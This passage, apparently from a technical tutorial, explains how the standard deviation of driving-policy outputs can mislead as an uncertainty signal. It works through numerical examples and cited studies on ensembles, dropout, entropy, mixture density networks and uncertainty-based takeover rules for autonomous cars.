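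The variance is clearly not random, and it is high in scenes where the right speed depends on what someone else does next. It looks weaker as a predictor of failure, because nothing went wrong in 84 of the top 100 moments. At the average rate in the table, one evaluation contains roughly 55 collisions with vehicles, so most of them must have happened outside the top 100. A random sample of 100 moments would have helped as a comparison, because traffic interactions are common on these routes and some of the 83 would have turned up anyway.

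## Where the standard deviation misleads

The standard deviation of a driving policy's outputs can be large at a junction the policy handles well and small just before the policy leaves the road. These errors follow from what the standard deviation measures, so they can occur even when the code has no bug. They have several causes, most of which leave a recognisable pattern in recorded drives.

### Noise at a familiar junction

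Some good drivers turn the wheel early at a junction and others turn it late at the same junction, so the outputs of a policy that has learned their behaviour correctly have a wide spread there. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2021) calls this aleatoric spread "policy uncertainty" and uses "model uncertainty" for the epistemic kind.

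Suppose the training data contain 10,000 passes through one junction, with an average steering angle of 12° and a standard deviation of 4°. Five networks trained on this data all predict a σ of 4° there, and their means have a standard deviation of only 0.1°. On a farm track unlike anything in the data, each network predicts a σ of 0.5°, but the means have a standard deviation of 2°. By the law of total variance, the total standard deviation is √(4² + 0.1²) = 4.0° at the junction and √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.1° on the track. An alarm set at 3° would therefore go off at the junction but not on the track, where the networks disagree 20 times as much. If engineers also used the total standard deviation to choose new training data, they would collect more passes through the junction. Another 10,000 passes would reduce the standard error of the average angle from 0.04° to 0.03°, but the standard deviation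 of the drivers' steering angles would still be 4°.

This failure appears in a log as high values that recur at the same places on every drive, even though the car passes through them without trouble. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* maps EnDfuser's speed variance along the Longest6 routes, which run through towns from the training data. High values cluster at junctions and bends, and the sharpest rises coincide with hazards that the simulator stages there. The paper attributes at least part of the variance to other road users and traffic lights, whose behavior would not become predictable with more demonstrations. But some frames in these drives were certainly unfamiliar, such as those just after a collision, because the training data contain no collisions. The paper acknowledges that variance alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

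EnDfuser's planned paths also spread sideways for a reason unrelated to the traffic. The simulator gives the car only the next point on its route, and these points are about 30 metres apart. When a planned path runs past the next point, the planner has no instruction for the rest of it, and the candidate paths fan out. The controller uses only the first second of the path for speed and the first three metres for heading, so measuring the spread at the last waypoint would record a lot of uncertainty that doesn't affect the driving.

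If retraining the network on half the data hardly changes σ at the junction, more recordings of the same kind will probably not reduce it. That doesn't prove that drivers differ there. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) suggests that a network too small to fit a complicated function can keep its loss low by predicting a large variance wherever it fits badly. Seitzer and colleagues criticise a weighting in the Gaussian likelihood loss that makes this worse. An error at a junction where σ is 4° has one-sixteenth as much influence on the mean as the same error on a road where σ is 1°. Repeating the comparison with a larger network would help to distinguish a noisy junction from one that is hard to learn.

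For some purposes, it is right to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues train a reinforcement-learning agent to stay close to an imitation policy where that policy's total variance is small, and let it explore where the variance is large. Exploring makes sense both where human drivers differ and where data are missing. In simulations of a left turn across traffic and a roundabout, the researchers found that an imitation policy whose variance included both kinds of uncertainty could improve the agent's training and test results, especially on harder tasks.

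### A small σ on an unfamiliar road

The Gaussian likelihood loss controls σ only at inputs in the training data. If that data contains no snow-covered roads, σ on such a road is whatever the network's weights happen to produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) reports this problem in networks that predict the next state of simulated robots. The predicted variance was well behaved near the training data, but elsewhere it occasionally fell to zero or grew towards infinity.

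For example, suppose that drivers in the training data steered more erratically on darker roads. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the network has learned a σ of 2° at 0.2 and 0.5° at 0.6, the brightest road in the data, and log σ² falls linearly between them. Snow has a brightness of 0.9. If the trend continues beyond the training data, σ on snow is 0.18°, lower than on any road in that data. With the opposite slope, σ on snow would be 5.7°, which would trigger an alarm, but only because the trend happened to run in that direction.

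In a log, σ stays low and steady until the car goes off the road. A σ outside the range that the network produced on its training data is an earlier clue, whether it is too low or too high. The 2018 paper's remedy is to keep the variance inside that range. It passes each predicted log-variance ℓ through a soft ceiling and then a soft floor:

ℓ′ = ℓ_max − log(1 + e^(ℓ_max − ℓ))

ℓ″ = ℓ_min + log(1 + e^(ℓ′ − ℓ_min))

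where ℓ_max and ℓ_min are the highest and lowest log-variances found in training. The paper reports that this helped significantly. In the snow example, it raises σ from 0.18° to 0.53°. That removes the absurd value, but 0.53° is still close to the σ of the easiest familiar road, so an alarm would remain silent.

In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) train the variance on invented inputs. They start from points in the training data and move them step by step to nearby places where data are scarce. At these points, an extra term in the loss pulls the variance towards a high value chosen in advance. They can train the mean first so that the extra term doesn't reduce its accuracy. In a simple regression problem, invented inputs near the training data were enough to give the desired variance farther out as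 well.

In that problem, they set the high value to the largest noise in the data. The same choice would give snow a σ of 2°, which is much safer than 0.18° but identical to the σ of a dark, familiar road. An engineer would have to choose a higher value to tell the two apart. The method also needs an estimate of how densely the training data cover each region of the input space, which is hard to obtain for camera images.

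A predicted σ may still rise on unfamiliar roads, although nothing in its training ensures that it will. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) tested uncertainty estimates for trajectory prediction on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, and on several kinds of unfamiliar scene. The median aleatoric uncertainty was higher in every kind of unfamiliar scene than in the original data, but epistemic uncertainty separated the two better. In all but one kind, the median epistemic uncertainty exceeded the upper quartile of the original data, so at least half of the unfamiliar scenes scored higher than three-quarters of the familiar ones.

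Results from a real car are less encouraging for predicted noise. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving*, recorded 42,400 frames of expert driving and staged 369 abnormal situations on a test site, such as driving across two lanes or nearly hitting a stopped vehicle. They compared several scores for telling abnormal driving from expert driving. The predicted aleatoric uncertainty was not the best score for any of the five types of hazard. A quantity they call epistemic uncertainty was best for poor lane-keeping and unstable driving. For near-collisions, dangerous overtaking and dangerous lane changes, the best score was the rebuilding error of a separate network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This error tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs and does not depend on the spread of any output.

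### Two good ways round an obstacle

Suppose a fallen branch lies in the road and a planner produces many candidate steering angles. Half are near −10° and half near +10°, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5°. The overall variance is 10² + 0.5² = 100.25 square degrees, so the standard deviation is 10.0°. Almost all of this spread comes from the distance between the groups. If the branch were wider and the groups were at −20° and +20°, the overall standard deviation would double, although the angles within each group would be just as close together.

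Entropy measures how thinly a distribution is spread over the possible values, regardless of where those values lie. For a normal distribution with σ in degrees, it is ½ log(2πeσ²), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If a distribution consists of two equal groups that do not overlap, its entropy is that of one group plus log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the choice between them.

| Steering angles | Standard deviation | Entropy (nats) | Share within 1° of the mean |
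|---|---|---|---|
| One group at 0°, with a standard deviation of 0.5° | 0.5° | 0.73 | 95% |
| Two groups at ±10° | 10.0° | 1.42 | 0% |
| Two groups at ±20° | 20.0° | 1.42 | 0% |
| One normal distribution as wide as the ±10° groups | 10.0° | 3.72 | 8% |

Both distributions with a standard deviation of 10.0° would trigger the same alarm, but their entropies differ by 2.3 nats. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the two groups effectively occupy a tenth as much of the steering range as the broad distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the entropy of a batch of planned action sequences as one of its failure signals. Entropy is harder to estimate than a standard deviation because, with only a handful of samples, the result depends heavily on how an engineer groups or smooths them. High entropy can also come from either noise or ignorance, and the value alone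 doesn't show which.

The distance between groups can even be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty. Oh and colleagues used a network that outputs several normal curves, each with its own mean, variance and weight. They called the average of the variances aleatoric and the spread of the means epistemic. At the branch, their formula would give 0.25 square degrees of aleatoric uncertainty and 100 of epistemic. But if the network has learned the drivers' two choices perfectly, more recordings would leave the 100 unchanged. The means all come from one network, so their spread does not measure disagreement between plausible networks. Their results suggest that the score may still be useful for finding unstable driving, but calling it epistemic does not explain why.

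The opposite danger is that a policy steers between the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) describes a car that could pass an obstacle on either side with equal probability. Under a squared-error loss, the best single answer is the average of the two angles, which points the car straight at the obstacle. In the branch example, steering at 0° has an expected squared error of 100.25, compared with 200.25 for either good action, so minimizing the loss favors a collision over a correct choice of side.

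The network's architecture then determines whether the standard deviation gives any warning. If the policy outputs a mean of 0° with a σ of 10°, the large σ is a useful warning that the mean may be far from what any driver did. If five separate networks, all trained with squared error, each output one angle, the angles may all be near 0°. Their standard deviation is then close to zero as the car heads for the branch. A planner that follows one of its candidate paths may pass the branch safely even though its standard deviation is 10.0°.

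A histogram of the samples usually shows the problem, because the middle is empty. In an automatic log, a quick test is to count the samples within half a standard deviation of the mean. In a normal distribution, 38 per cent fall there, compared with none in the branch example. Engineers can group the samples and compute the standard deviation within the group the car will follow, which is 0.5° in this example. They should also record the size of each group, since a 50–50 split and a 99–1 split may call for different responses.

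Michelmore and colleagues proposed another remedy, decision confidence, which is the probability that a network drawn at random from the plausible ones would choose an angle within ε of the chosen one. Suppose each of the two groups represents half of the plausible networks and ε is 1°. Steering at 0° then has a confidence of almost zero, and steering at +10° has a confidence of 0.48. A threshold of 0.7 would correctly reject the average, but it would also reject both good actions.

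Decision confidence needs many samples if its error is to be small. By a bound that Michelmore and colleagues use, n samples are enough for an error of at most θ, except with probability γ, if

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent certainty takes 185 samples, and keeping it to at most 0.05 takes 738. The bound holds for any distribution, so fewer samples may be enough in practice.

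A planner with two good paths, one to each side, can still fail if it keeps switching between them. EnDfuser, for example, picks one of its candidate paths at random for every sensor frame. If both sides were always equally likely, the chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row would be 0.2 per cent. In practice, the car's first movement to one side may make that side more likely, but the standard deviation cannot show whether this has happened.

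*ActProbe* (2026) measures this kind of inconsistency directly in robot policies. It compares each planned sequence of actions with the previous one and also uses the size of the planned actions, so it needs only the single plan that the robot would compute anyway. It often raised an alert before the failure was visible, and on unfamiliar tasks its AUC for early detection was 9.0 per cent better than that of the methods it was compared with. A policy that alternates between left and right would score as inconsistent, but one that always plans left, or that steers steadily at the branch, would score as consistent. *ActProbe* could therefore detect steady steering at the branch only through the size of the actions, if at all.

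### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. For continuous actions, such as steering, their policies have an exploration σ that is the same in every state, so it is useless for ranking scenes. An engineer can check for this by printing a policy's σ for a few hundred different frames.

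PPO is often used with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for random actions that discourages a policy from settling on one behaviour too early. The bonus raises σ without changing what the policy has learned. Suppose that random actions with a standard deviation of σ degrees reduce the reward by 0.01σ², and that the bonus is c times the entropy. For a normal distribution, entropy is log σ plus a constant, so training maximises c log σ − 0.01σ², which gives σ = √(50c). With c = 0.02, σ is 1°, and with c = 0.08 it is 2°. The second policy would look twice as unsure on every road only because an engineer chose a larger c.

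In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used the entropy of a PPO policy, which measures how random its choice of action is, to detect unfamiliar states. They expected training to lower the entropy in states that occur in training and leave it higher elsewhere, because good behaviour is mostly not random. Their Policy Entropy Classifier needs no examples of unfamiliar states and no second network. With three possible actions, the entropy is 0.11 nats if one has a probability of 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, and 1.10 nats if all three are equally likely.

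The classifier was tested in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Forty policies each trained on four levels for 2.5 million steps, and only the eight that reached the highest possible score were tested. Each of the eight played its four training levels and newly generated ones. The test set had about 20,000 states, half of them from training levels. Here the AUC is the chance that a state from a new level has higher entropy than one from a training level.

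The final policies had a median AUC of 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76). Three methods that examine the game images without using the policy had medians of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best result came from the policies after their first training update, which had a median of 0.74 (range 0.71 to 0.78). The experimenters suggest that the early network still contained general features of the game's images, and that later training replaced these with features useful for winning.

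That result is hard to reconcile with the reason for using entropy. Entropy did fall during training, as predicted, but after one update a policy has had almost no time to become less random in familiar states, so something else probably made its entropy informative. The early policy also cannot play the game, so a car would have to run it alongside the policy that drives. Actions in CoinRun are discrete, and the method has no direct equivalent for steering with a constant σ, because the entropy is then constant too. Finally, the test measures whether a level is new, but a policy might well complete a new level, and Sedlmeier and colleagues list that case as an open question.

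Bykovets and colleagues had less success with entropy on four Atari games. Their unfamiliar states came from advanced levels that the trained policies had not reached. Entropy had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.53, and the probability of the most likely action had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.53, so neither was better than guessing. They had expected this because a policy may spread its probability over several equally good actions, and the size of the entropy bonus affects both scores.

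The alternative, Masksembles, also uses a standard deviation, but takes it across the outputs of four overlapping parts of one network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off. Its AUC was 0.79, 0.86 and 0.77 on three of the games and 0.58 on the fourth. On four simulated robots with continuous actions, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. The Masksembles policies earned 6 to 21 per cent less reward on the robot tasks than an ordinary network. Disagreement was not always a useful signal. An ensemble of four networks had AUCs from 0.40 to 0.51 on the games, but it had also failed to learn them, scoring 123 points in one where the ordinary policy scored 3,899.

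They also observe that PPO updates the network only with data from its most recent behaviour, so the network may forget situations it has stopped visiting. A car that often drifted onto the verge early in training might have learned to recover and then lost that ability once it drove well. A search of the complete training log would suggest that the verge is familiar, but it may no longer be familiar to the final network.

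If a system uses σ to share control, a wrong value translates into wrong steering. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, combine a learned policy with a handcrafted controller by the formula

μ = (μ₁σ₂² + μ₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ belong to the policy and μ₂ and σ₂ to the controller. The more certain of the two has more influence. Suppose the policy steers at 10° with a σ of 1° and the controller at 0° with a σ of 2°. The combined angle is 8°. If the policy is in unfamiliar surroundings and its σ correctly rises to 4°, the combined angle falls to 2°. If σ₁ only describes exploration, it may stay at 1°, and the policy keeps most of the control.

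For this reason they took σ₁ from several separately trained policies. On two routes through a cluttered office, a single policy collided both times. The combined system finished in 135 and 117 seconds, while the handcrafted controller took 274 and 277. Their σ₁² includes the policies' average exploration variance as well as the disagreement between their means, so it is not purely epistemic. Two routes are also a small sample. But the result is consistent with disagreement adding information that exploration variance does not provide.

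A driving system in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates uncertainty from predicted future reward instead of the spread of the actions. Several output branches of its network each predict a distribution of that reward. In one version, the system averages the worst outcomes in each branch's distribution and uses the variance of these averages across branches as epistemic uncertainty. It uses the spread of the bad outcomes within the predicted distribution as aleatoric uncertainty. An entropy bonus would not directly inflate either quantity, but both measure uncertainty about reward, so neither can be read in degrees of steering.

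### The same angle at different speeds

A standard deviation in degrees ignores what those degrees do to the car. If the tyres do not slip, the sideways acceleration is approximately

a = v² · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.7 metres, a wheel angle of 1° produces about 0.16 m/s² at 5 metres per second and 5.8 m/s² at 30. After half a second, the car would be 2 centimetres off its line at the lower speed and 73 centimetres at the higher one.

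Ranking scenes by the standard deviation of the steering angle can place a more dangerous scene below a safer one. Suppose the standard deviation is 5° as the car enters a car park at 3 metres per second and 0.5° on a motorway at 30. An error of one standard deviation causes a sideways acceleration of 0.29 m/s² in the car park and 2.9 m/s² on the motorway, but an alarm set at 2° would sound only in the car park. In a log, this problem appears as many alarms at walking pace and almost none at high speed. Engineers can largely correct it by converting each sampled angle into an acceleration before taking the standard deviation. If the planner outputs whole paths, a better test is to count how many of them would hit something, because an error of half a metre matters more beside a wall than beside an empty lane.

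EnDfuser's braking threshold corresponds to a standard deviation in speed of 0.63 metres per second, which is 28 per cent of the car's average speed on the LAV benchmark but would be only 2 per cent of motorway speed. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cautions that speed variance may not suffice over a larger range of speeds and that the fixed threshold is unlikely to generalise.

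The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean to correct for scale, fails when the mean is close to zero. This happens for steering on every straight road and for speed whenever the car is stationary. EnDfuser's variance sometimes rises in the second case, just before the car pulls away.

Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, used this ratio to decide when a human should take over. Their steering network is Bayesian, so each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The controller draws several sets of weights, computes a steering value with each and calculates the coefficient of variation, σ/μ × 100. They trained the network on LiDAR distances and a conventional controller's steering on one track in TORCS, a racing simulator. It completed a lap of a similar 7-kilometre track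 at a target speed of 60 miles per hour without leaving the road or needing help.

On two harder tracks, the human took over if the ratio stayed beyond ±3 for 0.1 seconds (50 simulation steps). The network regained control once the ratio had stayed within ±3 for the same time. Kumari and colleagues report one takeover on one track, at a hairpin bend, and takeovers at some of the hairpins on the other. They interpret the takeovers as signs of the network's low confidence on bends unlike those in its training data.

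The arithmetic suggests that the takeovers should have happened elsewhere. With the formula as stated, the network keeps control only while σ is below 3 per cent of the mean. If σ is 0.5° in a hairpin and the mean is 20°, the ratio is 2.5 per cent and the network continues. If σ is 0.05° on a straight and the mean is 0.1°, the ratio is 50 per cent and the human takes over, although σ is a tenth as large. The 50-step rule would ignore a brief moment when the steering passes through zero, but 50 steps cover less than 3 metres of road at 60 miles per hour, so a long straight should still trigger a takeover.

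The paper does not explain why this didn't happen. The program may omit the factor of 100, in which case the human takes over only if σ exceeds three times the mean. One sentence of the results also attributes the high ratios to a random forest, a different type of model. The experiment had no comparison runs in which the network drove the hairpins alone, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the takeovers. It shows that a rule of this kind can run in a simulator, but gives little reason to trust the ratio.

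The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, can work better for a quantity whose mean is normally far from zero. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) applies it to a simulated lorry on a motorway. Ten networks estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and the lorry rejects any action whose estimates have a coefficient of variation above a threshold. If it rejects every action, it stays in its lane and brakes hard. Each step of fast, safe driving gives a reward of nearly 1, and later rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step, so the total is close to 100 in good conditions. A standard deviation of 2 is then only 2 per cent of the mean. But a collision or driving too close to another vehicle reduces the reward by 10, so the mean may approach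 zero in dangerous traffic, and the coefficient would rise even if the networks agreed as closely as before.

For steering, dividing σ by a fixed scale is safer than dividing it by the mean. The scale can be the standard deviation of steering over the training data, or an acceleration that passengers and tyres can tolerate. Someone who still wants a relative measure can add a constant to the denominator, for example by dividing σ by |μ| + 2°. The ratio is then 2.4 per cent for the straight-road example and 2.3 per cent for the hairpin, so the straight no longer dominates. But the constant is arbitrary, and the ratio still does not account for speed.

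## Estimating ignorance from disagreement between driving networks

Networks trained on the same driving recordings tend to produce similar outputs on the roads in those recordings, because training penalises each network for departing from the same expert. Training does not constrain their outputs in this way on other roads, so they can differ more there. The size of the disagreement can therefore serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can obtain it from an ensemble, one network with Monte Carlo dropout, or several output branches on a shared network.

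### The ensemble procedure

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* gives a widely used recipe. Applied to steering, it has six steps.

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The paper recommends five.
2. Give each network different random starting weights and train it on the whole dataset, shuffled differently each time. With the Gaussian likelihood loss, network m learns to output a mean μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ.
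3. Run all M networks on the current sensor input.
4. Average the values of σₘ². This is the aleatoric variance.
5. Compute the variance of the means, (1/M) Σ μₘ² − ((1/M) Σ μₘ)². This is the epistemic variance.
6. Add the two, as in the law of total variance, and take the square root to get the total standard deviation in degrees.

Different starting weights matter because training can end in many solutions that fit the data about equally well. An older way to make the members differ is to train each on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and resampling made the predictions worse in the paper's experiments, but Petrazzini and Antonelo resample the demonstrations for their five networks.

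Many ensembles for control don't learn σ and train with squared error instead. Step 4 then has nothing to average, so the spread of the means is the only uncertainty estimate. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this spread was a worse estimate of predictive uncertainty than the full recipe. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) fitted ten networks to eight points without noise and compared the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Networks trained with squared error for 300 passes through the data resembled the Gaussian process about as closely as networks that also learned σ and trained for 2,400 passes. The two results are compatible because the eight points had no noise for σ to represent. Squared error may be enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty alone, but human driving is noisy, so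 the spread would underestimate the total uncertainty.

### Two scenes with the same total

Suppose five networks produce the following steering angles in two scenes.

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the five networks | 0°, 0.1°, −0.1°, 0.1°, −0.1° | −2.6°, −1.3°, 0°, 1.3°, 2.6° |
| σ of every network | 2.0° | 0.8° |
| Average σ² (square degrees) | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Variance of the means (square degrees) | 0.008 | 3.38 |
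| Total variance (square degrees) | 4.008 | 4.02 |
| Total standard deviation | 2.0° | 2.0° |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.09° | 1.84° |

The means average zero in both scenes, so their variance is the average of their squares. In scene B that is (6.76 + 1.69 + 0 + 1.69 + 6.76)/5 = 3.38, which gives a standard deviation of 1.84°. An alarm based on the total standard deviation would treat the scenes alike. An alarm based on one network's σ would rank scene A as more uncertain, although the networks disagree roughly 20 times as much in scene B.

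In scene A, the networks agree on the angle and on how much good drivers scatter around it. The standard deviation of 2.0° alone gives the operator no reason to hand over control or to send cars out to record more scenes like this one. The recorded drivers' angles are still worth checking, because five networks that each fit a single normal curve would give the same output whether the angles form one group around 0° or two groups near −2° and +2°, as they might around a small obstacle. The car can steer at the mean if there is one group, but should commit to one side if there are two.

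In scene B, each network predicts little scatter, but the networks disagree about where to steer. Only one of the five outputs the average angle of 0°, so the average does not represent a consensus. The operator should slow the car and, if a driver or backup controller can handle the scene better, hand over control. The recording should go to the top of the labelling list, because training on more scenes like it ought to reduce the disagreement. If the networks still disagree after retraining, the new data may not have resembled the scene closely enough.

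Using the total variance for a decision that depends on ignorance can lead to a poor choice. Rana and colleagues, for example, use the ensemble's total variance to divide control between a learned policy and a handcrafted controller. If the controller's σ is also 2.0°, it gets half the control in both scenes. With the epistemic variance alone, its share would be 0.2 per cent in scene A and 46 per cent in scene B.

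### Weights or sampled actions

The spread of an ensemble's means is also a standard deviation of outputs, so "the standard deviation" and "epistemic uncertainty" may both refer to standard deviations. The standard deviation measures disagreement between networks if the weights vary, but if only the sampled action varies, it measures the spread of one network's predicted distribution over actions. The spread of the 128 paths in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, for example, comes from sampled actions.

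A team with a generative planner can measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training five planners, drawing n paths from each and converting the paths to steering angles. The average variance within a planner is the aleatoric part, and the variance between the planners' average angles is the epistemic part. But an average of n samples has a sampling error with variance σ²/n. In scene A, with six paths per planner, this error would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.8°, nine times the real disagreement. With 128 paths, the standard deviation from sampling would still be 0.18°. Engineers can subtract σ²/n from the variance between planners, but a very small disagreement would remain hard to measure.

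Some teams train several copies of a planner to reduce the effect of chance on their benchmark scores. EnDfuser's developers, for example, trained three. These teams already have a small ensemble they can use for estimating ignorance from disagreement.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Engineers normally use dropout only in training, where it reduces the network's reliance on any one unit. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on when the network drives and apply steps 4 to 6 above, using repeated passes through one network in place of ensemble members. Kendall and Gal explain that if dropout precedes every layer of weights, each pass acts like a draw from an approximate distribution over plausible networks.

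The approximation has a setting that directly affects the answer. Suppose the steering angle is a sum of contributions cᵢ from the units in the last hidden layer. Each unit stays on with probability q, and the network divides the surviving contributions by q to keep the average unchanged. If dropout acts only there, the variance across passes is

((1 − q)/q) Σ cᵢ²

Raising the dropout rate from 5 to 30 per cent, with the same weights, makes the standard deviation 2.9 times as large. Engineers would normally retrain at the new rate, which would change the weights, but a standard deviation in degrees obtained from dropout still can't be interpreted without knowing the dropout rate.

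The formula also suggests that the spread will tend to be wider when the contributions are large, as they may be in a sharp turn. This complicates a result from *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018), in which researchers trained a steering network on over seven hours of driving in a modified Toyota Prius. They used spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps (the grids of values that image layers compute) because neighbouring values in a map are strongly correlated. The variance rose on tighter turns, where the training data were also scarcer, and the researchers attributed the rise to greater model uncertainty. That may be right, but larger steering outputs could also explain some of the increase. Comparing common and rare scenes with the same steering angle would help to separate the two explanations. On a measure that penalises large errors with low uncertainty,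 spatial dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67 (lower is better).

Some dropout formulas also add a constant to the variance for noise. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* uses the reciprocal of 0.00328, or about 305. If the outputs are in degrees, this is a standard deviation of 17.5° on every road, in a simulator that limits steering to 25° either way. An engineer estimating only epistemic uncertainty should leave this constant out.

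### Mutual information for steering classes

The same paper also treats steering as a choice among 200 classes, each 0.25° wide. The network gives a probability to every class, and 128 dropout passes produce 128 such distributions. For classes, the counterpart of the variance of the means is mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the distribution from network or pass m, p̄ is the average of all M distributions, and H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, where the sum is over the classes. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual distributions. The difference between them is due to disagreement among the distributions.

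Suppose the only classes are left and right. If every pass gives each a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the passes are both 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. This is what should happen at an obstacle that good drivers go around on either side. If half the passes give left 99 per cent and the other half give right 99 per cent, the average is still 50–50, so its entropy is again 0.69 and does not distinguish the two cases. But each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64.

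Unlike variance, mutual information ignores the distance between steering angles, so passes split between 0° and 0.25° score as high as passes split between full left and full right. With classes this narrow, a high value may reflect a harmless disagreement, and the variance of the passes' average angles is a useful check. Mutual information also cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 for five networks and 4.85 for 128 passes, so a small ensemble may be unable to reach a threshold chosen with many passes. The paper nevertheless found mutual information to be a promising indicator of upcoming crashes.

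### A mixture density network

Repeated passes take time. In 2018, Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, proposed splitting the variance in a single pass. A mixture density network outputs K normal curves, as the network of Oh and colleagues did, with weights πₖ, means μₖ and variances σₖ². Its total variance is

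Var(y|x) = Σ πₖσₖ² + Σ πₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. Like Oh and colleagues, they call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. A pass took 48 milliseconds, against 1,209 for 50 dropout samples.

The labels were tested on artificial data in three ways. In the first test, the data from one quarter of the input space was removed. Both terms rose there, but the dropout method barely detected the gap. In the second, heavy noise was added instead, and the first term rose while the second was high in some places and low in others. In the third, each input had two correct outputs, f(x) and −f(x), with no noise and no missing data. The first term stayed low, and the second rose with the distance between the outputs.

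That last result undermines the labels, because Choi and colleagues describe a driver who could pass a car on the left or the right as a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, but their method gives low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty.

The driving test placed a virtual car among recorded traffic from US Highway 101. A program generated the demonstrations of an aggressive driving style. When the chosen variance exceeded a threshold set by hand, a cautious rule-based controller took over. The table shows the results with all the recorded cars and with 70 per cent of them. Collisions include leaving the track.

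| Controller | Collisions, all cars | Time, all cars | Lane changes, all cars | Collisions, 70% of cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten curves, switching on the spread of means | 0% | 15.8 s | 1.62 | 0% |
| Ten curves, switching on the average variance | 0% | 17.5 s | 0.09 | 1.2% |
| Ten curves, no uncertainty switch | 7.5% | 16.4 s | 1.67 | 3.5% |
| One curve, no uncertainty switch | 15.1% | 17.2 s | 1.38 | 25.6% |
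| Squared error, no uncertainty switch | 28.3% | 17.4 s | 2.05 | 41.9% |
| Rule-based controller only | 0% | 18.5 s | 0 | 1.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 53 runs with all cars and 86 with fewer, so 1.2 per cent is a single collision. Both uncertainty switches removed nearly all the collisions. Switching on the spread of means still let the car overtake, whereas switching on the average variance made it drive almost like the cautious controller. The comparison is not quite even, because the emergency distance rule acted when the car ahead was within 1.5 metres for the first controller and within 2.5 metres for the others. The results support using the spread of means as a practical switch for this car, whether or not it should be called epistemic uncertainty.

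### Doubt as a rule for who drives

Menda and colleagues used an ensemble to decide when a policy that is still learning should be in control. Letting the learner drive, as DAgger does, can be dangerous early in training. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, lets the learner act only if it passes two tests.

- Under the doubt rule, the variance of the ensemble's actions must be no more than a limit χ.
- Under the discrepancy rule, the squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action must be no more than a limit τ.

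The doubt rule assumes that experts keep away from danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails where good drivers regularly pass close to danger, as on a street with parked cars on both sides. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

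Their experiments involved no driving. In the first, ten networks learned to balance a pendulum, and the two rules let the learner act in equally large parts of the state space. Under the doubt rule, the learner acted in states close to the demonstrations, while the discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where it matched the expert by chance. In the second, five networks controlled a simulated running robot. The doubt rule produced better learners for the same loss in the combined system's performance, and adding the discrepancy rule improved the learner slightly at one of five settings. Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing χ or τ.

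Kelly and colleagues provided a way to choose a threshold for doubt in HG-DAgger, where a human watches the policy drive and takes over whenever it seems unsafe. The system records the ensemble's doubt at each takeover. When training ends, it averages the last quarter of these values to set the threshold. It leaves out the earlier values because they come from networks that had seen less data.

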